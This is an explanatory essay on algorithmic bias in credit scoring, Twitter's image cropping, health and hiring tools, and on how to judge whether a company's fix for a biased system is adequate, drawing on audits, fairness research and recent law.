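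For example, suppose a bank gives a $10,000 limit to people with a long credit history and $4,000 to people with a short one. If 70 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women have a long history, the average limit is $8,200 for men and $7,000 for women. A regression that accounts for credit history would show no gender gap, because a man and a woman with the same history get the same limit. Yet women's average limit is about 15 per cent lower. Whether that is unfair depends partly on why fewer women have long histories and on how well a long history predicts repayment.

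The department recognised this problem, writing in its report that lawful credit scoring can "reflect and perpetuate societal inequality". It gave the example of payday loans, which are small, expensive and more common where banks are scarce. Payday lenders often don't report repaid loans, so repaying one may not improve a borrower's credit score, but an unpaid loan frequently ends up on her credit record and can lower her score.

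In a brief trial, Goldman Sachs had also let some applicants with little or no credit history share their record of buying Apple devices, and offered those it approved a credit limit of up to $2,500. The bank ended the trial because the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

The report did not include average credit limits or approval rates for men and women, or the regression results, so readers can't tell whether there was a gap before the adjustment or how much of it the credit characteristics explained. The analysis also covered only New York applications made before the complaints. The department's conclusion deserves more weight than the tweets because the department had the legal power and the data to answer its question, but outsiders can't check the statistics.

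### How Twitter cropped a picture

In September 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic previews seemed to show white faces more often than Black ones. One user posted a picture of a video call, and the preview showed him but not his Black colleague. Another picture included Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell, and the preview showed McConnell, WHYY reported in *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern*. Many people repeated the experiment, which anyone could do by posting a picture.

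Twitter had used the software since 2018 to crop large photographs to fit a small space. Its engineers trained a model on records of people's eye movements to predict "saliency", or where people will look. The model scored points across each picture, and the software cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point. Faces, text and areas of high contrast tended to score well.

Twitter first replied that it had tested for bias before launch and found none. In a blog post, *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company said it had put pairs of faces side by side, 200 times for each pair of groups, and counted which face the software chose. It admitted that it should have published the test, and promised a new analysis and more control for users.

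The old test was too small to be reassuring. With 200 trials, chance alone can easily move the result by seven percentage points in either direction, so software that chose white faces 54 per cent of the time would usually have passed. In a Twitter user's own experiment, the software chose Black faces more often, but with only 92 trials the margin of error was about ten points.

### The measured gaps

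Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, reported the new analysis in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They used photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also recorded each celebrity's gender and ethnic group. For each comparison they joined 10,000 randomly chosen pairs of photographs, which reduced the margin of error to one percentage point. The percentages in the first four rows are calculated from the gaps reported in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), and the percentage in the last row comes from the paper.

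| Comparison | Chosen more often | Chosen less often |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women, 58% | Men, 42% |
| White and Black people | White people, 54% | Black people, 46% |
| White and Black women | White women, 57% | Black women, 43% |
| White and Black men | White men, 52% | Black men, 48% |
| White women and Black men | White women, 63.5% | Black men, 36.5% |

The users were right that the software favoured white people, but it did so less consistently than the viral pictures might have suggested. Some users had also posted examples in which it favoured men over women, but the larger test found that it favoured women.

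The one-point margin accounts only for random sampling from this set of photographs. The set had just 213 white women, so the same pictures came up repeatedly, and ordinary users' photographs might give different results. Yee later told Tech Brew, for *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021), that the work was "pretty limited in scope" and had reduced race to Black and white.

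Contrast may explain part of the racial gap. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out, and the user whose test favoured Black faces had used a white background. When the researchers scored each photograph separately before comparing the pair, the preference for white men became a preference for Black men. They called the contrast explanation speculative and added that it would not excuse the result.

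They also checked a complaint that the software cropped pictures to women's bodies. In 100 photographs of each gender, no more than three crops missed the head, and those usually centred on something like the number on a sports shirt. This is some evidence that the software did not favour women's bodies, but such a small test could miss a rare fault. A user who sees only a woman's torso in a preview also cannot tell that the software centred the crop on the number.

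### Why a small gap could look large

The software always used the point with the highest score, however narrow its lead. If two people in a photograph scored 0.51 and 0.50, the preview would always show the first person and never the second. If the software instead chose between them at random, in proportion to their scores, the second person would appear in nearly half of the previews.

This helps explain how the viral pictures fit with the 54 per cent figure. The software cropped the Obama picture the same way each time, so reposting it a thousand times tested the software only once. Users were still affected, because the crop of a popular picture could hide the same person from everyone.

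Choosing whom to show at random would have made previews unpredictable, and Yee and colleagues doubted that showing groups at equal rates would solve the problem. Appearing in the preview helps someone if the picture shows software engineers, but may harm them if it shows criminals. The person posting the picture usually knew this context, but the software had no information about it.

Twitter reached a similar conclusion, writing that cropping was "a decision best made by people". By May 2021 its phone apps showed photographs of standard proportions in full, and users could see how a picture would look before posting it. This removed the cropping bias for those photographs without anyone having to repair the model. Very long or wide pictures still needed some other treatment, and Tech Brew described the old system as only partly shut down.

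### Paying strangers to find more bias

Twitter also published its code, and on 30 July 2021 it opened a competition to find harms that its staff had missed. Software companies often pay "bug bounties" to people who report security flaws, and Twitter billed this as the first bounty for algorithmic bias. Tech Brew (2021) reported that the prizes totalled $7,000.

The winner generated faces and altered them to see what raised their scores. The software gave higher scores to faces that were slim, young, smooth-skinned, light or warm in colour and stereotypically feminine. The next two entries showed that it disadvantaged people with white or grey hair and favoured English over Arabic script, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*. Twitter's paper had not tested for age, weight or language, so outsiders had found several new problems in little more than a week.

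AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* called the competition "an unprecedented experiment in openness", but said it fell far short of addressing the harms Twitter caused. That seems fair, because Twitter had invited the public to inspect a feature it was already giving up, which put little of its business at risk.

Elon Musk took over Twitter in late October 2022, and within about a week the company laid off the entire team behind the study and the bounty, VentureBeat reported in *Why Meta and Twitter's AI and ML layoffs matter*. Rumman Chowdhury had led the team. Amnesty International USA (2022) said it was "incredibly concerned" by the loss of this team and of Twitter's human rights staff. Twitter could keep showing photographs in full without specialists to monitor it, but further audits of its other algorithms could not continue without the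 team.

### What outsiders could check

| | Health tool | Apple Card | Twitter cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examined it | Independent researchers | State regulator | The company's own staff |
| What they had | Inputs, scores, target and patients' records | Bank records and data on nearly 400,000 applicants | The model and its code |
| What they published | Detailed results, code and artificial patient data | Conclusions, without the statistics behind them | Detailed results, code and a method for rebuilding the photo collection |
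| What outsiders still could not check | The manufacturer's national test, and any later change in hospitals | Average limits for men and women, and the regression | Effects on the pictures that users really posted |

Twitter's investigators were the least independent of the three groups, but their work was the easiest to check because anyone who doubted the 54 per cent figure could run the model and recount the results. New York's regulator was independent of the bank and could demand its records, but it gave readers the least to examine.

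Privacy explains some of these differences. Obermeyer and colleagues could not release real medical records, so they published artificial ones with similar statistical patterns. Others could use these to test the method, but not to confirm what had happened to the hospital's patients. New York could not have published people's credit files either, but it could have published average credit limits for men and women before and after the adjustment without identifying anyone.

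## How to judge whether a fix is adequate

Outsiders with access to data and code can see what a company changed, but they still have to decide whether the change was enough. Each of the nine questions below tests something different, so a fix can do well on one and badly on another.

Critics first need to say what harm the fix should prevent. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers about bias in language-processing software. Thirty gave allocative harm, such as unfair screening of job applicants, as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers also used "racial bias" for different faults. Some meant that software links Black people's names with unpleasant words, which affects the people a text describes. Others meant that filters rate posts in African-American English as more offensive, which affects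 the people who write them. Correcting the name associations would not stop a filter from deleting a Black user's harmless post. Blodgett and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which system behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

It also helps to ask whether the system works at all. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examines 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down in use or never did what the seller claimed. Michigan's MIDAS program falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud, and it would have been just as useless if it had accused every race at the same rate. Raji and colleagues found that audits of hiring tools usually check the four-fifths rule but rarely check whether the tool can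 predict anything. A program that picks applicants at random will nearly always pass the rule if there are enough applicants, because everyone has the same chance of being picked.

### Does the reported error stop?

A fix is adequate if anyone, including the person who reported the error, can repeat the original case and get an acceptable result. Google's first repair of its photo search failed even this simple test.

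A company can pass this test by correcting one famous case by hand. Goldman Sachs raised the credit limits of two well-known men's wives within days. Even if the original limits had been discriminatory, we would have learned nothing about other applicants from those increases.

### Do close variants of it stop?

A fix must still work when details that should not matter change, such as the photograph, the name or the wording of a search. The company should not know these variants in advance. When researchers retested the face-analysis systems of companies they had named, they used the same portraits as before. The systems did better on those faces, but new portraits would have been a stricter test.

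Testers may find it hard to decide which variants are close enough to count. They might reasonably treat "chimpanzee" as a variant of "gorilla", but "dog" is a less clear case. Any system will also fail if people try enough variants. Testers can avoid an endless argument by agreeing beforehand on the range of variants and an acceptable error rate.

### Do results hold for every subgroup?

A fix passes if the published results cover groups that combine traits, such as darker-skinned women, give the number of people in each group, and show that the system doesn't work much worse for any of them. This is hard to show when groups are small. If a tester tries the system on 20 people from one group and finds no errors, the true error rate for that group could still be as high as 14 per cent.

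Some statisticians also think that equal error rates are the wrong goal. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that equalising them can hurt the people it is supposed to help. Suppose a judge knows every defendant's true risk of reoffending and detains anyone whose risk is at least 50 per cent. (The figures are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
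| People with a 60% risk, all detained | 100 | 50 |
| People with a 20% risk, all released | 100 | 150 |
| Detained, but would not reoffend | 40 | 20 |
| Everyone who would not reoffend | 120 | 140 |
| **False positive rate** | **33%** | **14%** |

The judge applies the same standard to everyone, but group A's false positive rate is more than twice group B's because more of its members are high-risk. To lower group A's rate to 14 per cent, the judge would have to release 57 of its high-risk members, about 34 of whom would reoffend. Violent offenders usually know their victims, so many of the victims would probably be in group A too. The judge could instead raise group B's rate to 33 per cent by detaining about 33 of its low-risk members, but that would help nobody in group A.

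Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody. Sometimes an accurate estimate requires using gender or race. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60 per cent of the time. Women with a 7 were about as likely to reoffend as men with a 5, so a judge who ignored gender would be too harsh on women.

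Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extended the argument in a later version under the same title. They imagined a college that wants a diverse, well-prepared class. They proved that several popular fairness rules would typically give it a less diverse and less prepared class than it could get by choosing students directly for those two aims.

These are good reasons not to require equal error rates of every system. But the argument for a single threshold depends on accurate risk estimates, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrest records can overstate the risk posed by minority defendants, especially for minor drug offences. They also warn that a calibrated score can still be discriminatory. A bank could score people only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history, and so turn down reliable minority borrowers who live in risky areas.

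The objection is much weaker for face analysis. Group A's higher error rate comes from a real difference in risk, but no comparable difference justifies misclassifying darker-skinned women more often.

### Was the cause changed, or only the output?

The best evidence that a company has dealt with the cause of an error is that the error shrinks when only one thing is changed. The health-programme researchers got this result by changing only what the algorithm predicted. The cause may also lie in a step that few people examine, such as labelling the training data. Blodgett and colleagues describe a study in which people labelling tweets to train a filter were significantly less likely to call tweets in African-American English offensive when the researchers drew their attention to dialect. In that case, better instructions to the labellers might reduce the bias more than any adjustment to the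 finished filter.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, warn against looking for the cause only in the software. Courts and employers make the decisions, and the software is only one part of how they do it. Suppose a corrected risk tool passes a fairness test because it wrongly flags 20 per cent of harmless defendants, whether white or Black. If a judge then releases half of the flagged white defendants but only a quarter of the flagged Black ones, the court fails the same test, because it detains 10 per cent of harmless white defendants and 15 per cent of harmless Black ones.

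A fix can be adequate even if it leaves the cause alone. Often nobody knows the cause, and the person using the product may not care about it. Google Translate's paired translations were a good fix for users, and blocking an output can also be reasonable, as Google did with a photo label. But if another product uses the same model without the block, the insulting output can reappear there.

### Can outsiders check with a disclosed method?

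A company passes if it publishes enough for an outsider to repeat its test, including how it chose the cases, what counted as an error and whom it left out. New York City has tried to require something like this. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools must have an independent auditor test them every year and must post a summary online.

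The audits report an impact ratio, which compares selection rates as the four-fifths rule does. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and analysing 116 of these audits. In 53 per cent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8, so the law did reveal some possible problems. The low ratios appeared only when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not when they compared men and women alone.

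But the ratios are often unreliable, because in 83 per cent of the audits some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27 per cent, and their ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumes all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, which is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

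The law itself allows several other weaknesses:

- Auditors can leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often means Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.
- They can pool data from many employers, so an audit on one company's website may contain little or nothing about that company's own hiring.
- They can use invented data if real data are too scarce. Some audits used scores from a random number generator, which reveal nothing about the tool.
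- For tools that score people, they report how many in each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5 per cent could have a large racial gap that this figure doesn't show.

The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very bad result and legally keep using the tool. One auditor told clients that their tools had "passed", even where data on most applicants' race or sex was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no audit in which that auditor reported any failure.

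Enforcement has been weak too. The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. When the staff rang the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the right department. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, which included better handling of complaints.

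Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. This favors companies that avoid audits, because a company that publishes an honest one may give rejected applicants evidence against it, while a company that decides the law doesn't apply has faced little risk. Since January 2026, Illinois has instead banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to notify people about its use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

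Companies can fairly object that a fully public test is easy to prepare for. An auditor can address this by publishing the method but withholding some test cases until after the test.

### Does the fix last through later versions?

A software update can bring back an old fault. A fix is adequate in this respect if the company keeps the cases that exposed the error, runs them on each new version and publishes the results with the version number.

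New York's yearly audits should have provided such a record. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023, but found 2024 successors for only 13. Some employers or auditors overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Without software version numbers, readers could not tell whether a ratio changed because the software was different or because the applicants were. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive of every audit, which would cost little.

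A fix can also fail when the same software is used in a new setting. Selbst and colleagues point out that even two courts may have different concerns about fairness, so a tool tested in one court needs to be tested again in another. But repeating every test after every small update would be expensive and might discourage useful updates. A reasonable compromise is to run a short automatic test after each update and a full audit after a major change or a move to a new setting.

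### What does it cost, and who pays?

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that many different models can predict an outcome about equally well, and that some will have smaller gaps between groups than others. This challenges the assumption, which people often make, that making a system fairer must make it less accurate. If that assumption were true, a company could defend almost any disparity by pointing to the accuracy it would lose by removing it.

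Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of each would repay. A lender compares two models, each of which is right about 160 of the 200 people. (The figures are invented.)

| | Original model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 70 | 60 |
| Women approved | 50 | 60 |
| Good borrowers turned down | 5 men, 15 women | 10 men, 10 women |
| Bad borrowers approved | 15 men, 5 women | 10 men, 10 women |
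| **Women's approval rate ÷ men's** | **0.71** | **1.00** |

The lender makes the same number of loans and has the same number of defaults with either model, so its only added expense is the search for the alternative. At least five creditworthy men lose loans they would have received under the original model, but that model turned down three times as many creditworthy women as men, without any benefit to the lender.

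This matters in law because a less discriminatory alternative can decide the last step of a disparate-impact case. Courts have never settled exactly what counts as one. In 1989 the Supreme Court made such alternatives harder to prove. When Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law two years later, it restored the law as it stood the day before that ruling, without defining the test.

Black and colleagues argue that companies should have to search for alternatives, because they have the data and already compare many models to find an accurate one. Rejected applicants usually have neither the data nor the models. The plaintiffs suing Workday, for instance, could not get its customers' applicant records. An independent monitor of Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to approve loans, found models with smaller disparities and similar performance after a fairly limited search.

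A search for a fairer model won't always achieve much. A model that makes very few mistakes leaves little room to redistribute them, and a company may not know which changes to try. A developer who tests hundreds of models and picks the one with the smallest gap may have picked one whose gap was small by chance, so the developer needs to test it again on new data. Still, a company that says a fairer system would cost too much should be able to show what it tried.

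### The case against comparing results

Some people reject judging a system by its results for different groups. They hold that discrimination means treating a person worse because of race or sex, and that unequal results alone do not show this has happened. President Trump's April 2025 order states that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes" (text in Ballotpedia's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) says disparate-impact liability is unconstitutional because it requires race-based policies to even out results. The order also argues that the fear of being sued "all but requires" companies to balance their numbers by race (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of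 Discrimination*, 2025).

The order pushed federal agencies to drop pending disparate-impact cases and ask courts to lift existing settlements, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, which accuses the president of misunderstanding the law. In April 2026 the federal consumer finance agency removed disparate impact from its lending rules, effective 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the lending law.

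The worry about racial balancing is reasonable, because a nervous employer may well find it easier to adjust its numbers than to prove that its test is valid. Groups can also differ in ways no employer or lender caused. But disparate-impact law allows a disparity that a company can justify, so it does not require equal results.

A rule that only forbids unequal treatment would also leave serious faults undetected. The health programme's software did not use race, yet it ranked Black patients below white patients who were no sicker. Even someone who cares only about treating individuals equally has good reason to object, because equally ill people were treated differently. But the researchers would probably not have noticed this without comparing results by race.

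### Were those harmed told and compensated?

For a fix to be adequate, a company has to look for the people its system harmed, tell them what happened and offer a new decision, money or another suitable remedy. St George's made a start when it offered places to three applicants it had rejected. Most of the companies in these cases changed the product but, apart from apologising, did nothing for the people it had already affected.

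Finding out who was harmed is often easier with software than with human decisions, because a company that has kept its records can run the old cases through the corrected system. St George's could have removed the deductions for women and foreign names and recalculated every score. This is harder with machine learning, since two corrected models may be equally accurate but choose different people. In the lending example, nobody can say for certain which of the 15 creditworthy women would have got a loan from a fair model, but the lender could still invite all the women it rejected to apply again.

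The sociologist Jenny Davis wants redress to go much further. *Algorithmic Reparation* (Davis, Williams and Yang, 2021) criticises "algorithmic idealism", the belief that good enough data and mathematics can reward merit in a society that does not. *The Injustice of Fairness* (Davis and Williams, 2026) develops this into a case for replacing fairness with repair as the aim of algorithmic ethics. In an earlier summary, also titled *Algorithmic reparation*, Davis defines reparation as redress for systemic harm that pays attention to social categories such as race instead of trying to erase them. Technical fixes would be one part, often a minor one, of a wider response led by the communities affected.

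This approach addresses a problem the other tests miss. A lender that treats applicants with identical credit records the same way can still pass on the effects of past discrimination.

Davis argues that "fairness isn't working", and her main evidence is that bias persists despite years of research. But bias can shrink without disappearing, as Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women did. She also describes fairness as removing social differences from models, which does not fit methods that compare error rates by race and adjust for them. And a programme that helps a whole group will reach some people the system never harmed, while others bear part of the burden. People who think only unequal treatment is wrong will object to such a programme even more strongly than to disparate-impact law.

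### Should the system be used at all?

A system passes this last test if it does a worthwhile job better than the realistic alternative, and if the people subject to it, or their representatives, have had a say. Selbst and colleagues observe that engineers who start with software tend to keep improving it without ever asking whether to build it. They recommend particular caution where people disagree about what fairness means, or where nobody understands a situation well enough to model it. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) describes how humanities scholars have similarly called for "ethical refusal", or declining to build some technologies.

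Basic evidence of failure doesn't always stop a project. Raji and colleagues cite a face recognition pilot by New York's transport authority that continued despite a reported error rate of 100 per cent.

But dropping the software usually means going back to human judgement, which may be no fairer, as the later studies of British medical schools suggest. Refusing to use software is easiest to defend when the task is impossible or a mistake can put someone in jail, and harder when the software offers people help and its faults can be fixed.

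### Four cases compared

| Test | St George's program | Google Photos label | Microsoft's gender classifier | Health-programme tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported error stopped? | Yes, the school stopped using the program | Yes, within 14 hours | Nearly, from 20.8% to 1.5% for darker-skinned women | In a trial, mostly; in hospitals, unknown |
| Close variants stopped? | No, white applicants still had better odds in later years | Only for words on the blocked list | Unclear, since the retest used the same portraits | No, other products had the same bias |
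| Every subgroup? | Unknown | No figures published | Yes, for the four groups tested | Unknown; the study compared Black and white patients |
| Cause changed? | Partly, but people still made the decisions | No public evidence | Probably, though Microsoft gave few details | Yes, in the trial |
| Outsiders can check? | Partly, after 1989 | No, the block hides errors | Yes, in 2018; harder now | Partly |
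| Lasted? | Gaps in 1996 and 1997 | Block still there in 2023 | Until Microsoft retired the feature | Unknown |
| Who pays? | Mainly staff, who had to select by hand | Users who want to find primates | Mainly Microsoft | Some patients with high costs but less illness |
| Harmed people told and compensated? | Partly, with three places offered | An apology | None known | None known |
| Should it be used? | No, and the school dropped it | Yes, but few users need that label | Doubtful, and Microsoft retired it | Yes, with a better target |

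Some of these verdicts are debatable. The table's verdict on the health tool is harsher than the repair deserves, because nobody has published what happened in hospitals. Google's fix does better on the first test than on almost any other, and that may be enough for someone who mainly wants never to see the insult again.

### Where the tests conflict

Face recognition that works better for darker-skinned people also makes them easier to track, so making it accurate for everyone can conflict with reducing surveillance. Better software can also produce more mistakes if people use it more. Suppose police make 1,000 searches a year and 1 per cent return false matches, which is 10. If an upgrade cuts the rate to 0.2 per cent and the police, now more confident, make 10,000 searches, they get 20. A town avoids some of this problem if it decides whether to use the technology before paying to improve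 it.

Measuring race can conflict with privacy. Almost every test of subgroups requires knowing who belongs to which group, but many people would rather not tell an employer or a bank their ethnic origin. New York's audits of hiring tools exclude people who don't disclose it from the calculations, and guessing race from names and addresses introduces errors. As a compromise, British researchers proposed that medical schools keep such data from the people who make admissions decisions.

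The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing. Article 10 requires developers to use relevant and sufficiently representative data, to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take steps against them. European privacy law normally restricts the use of data about ethnic origin, so the Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias when other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be good enough. Developers must limit access to this sensitive data and cannot pass it to anyone else.

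Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, with a latest start date of December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. The proposal would let developers of other systems use sensitive data for bias checks too. Article 10 also requires developers to delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. This protects the people who supplied it, but a developer who wants to repeat the test on the next version may have to ask for the same information again.
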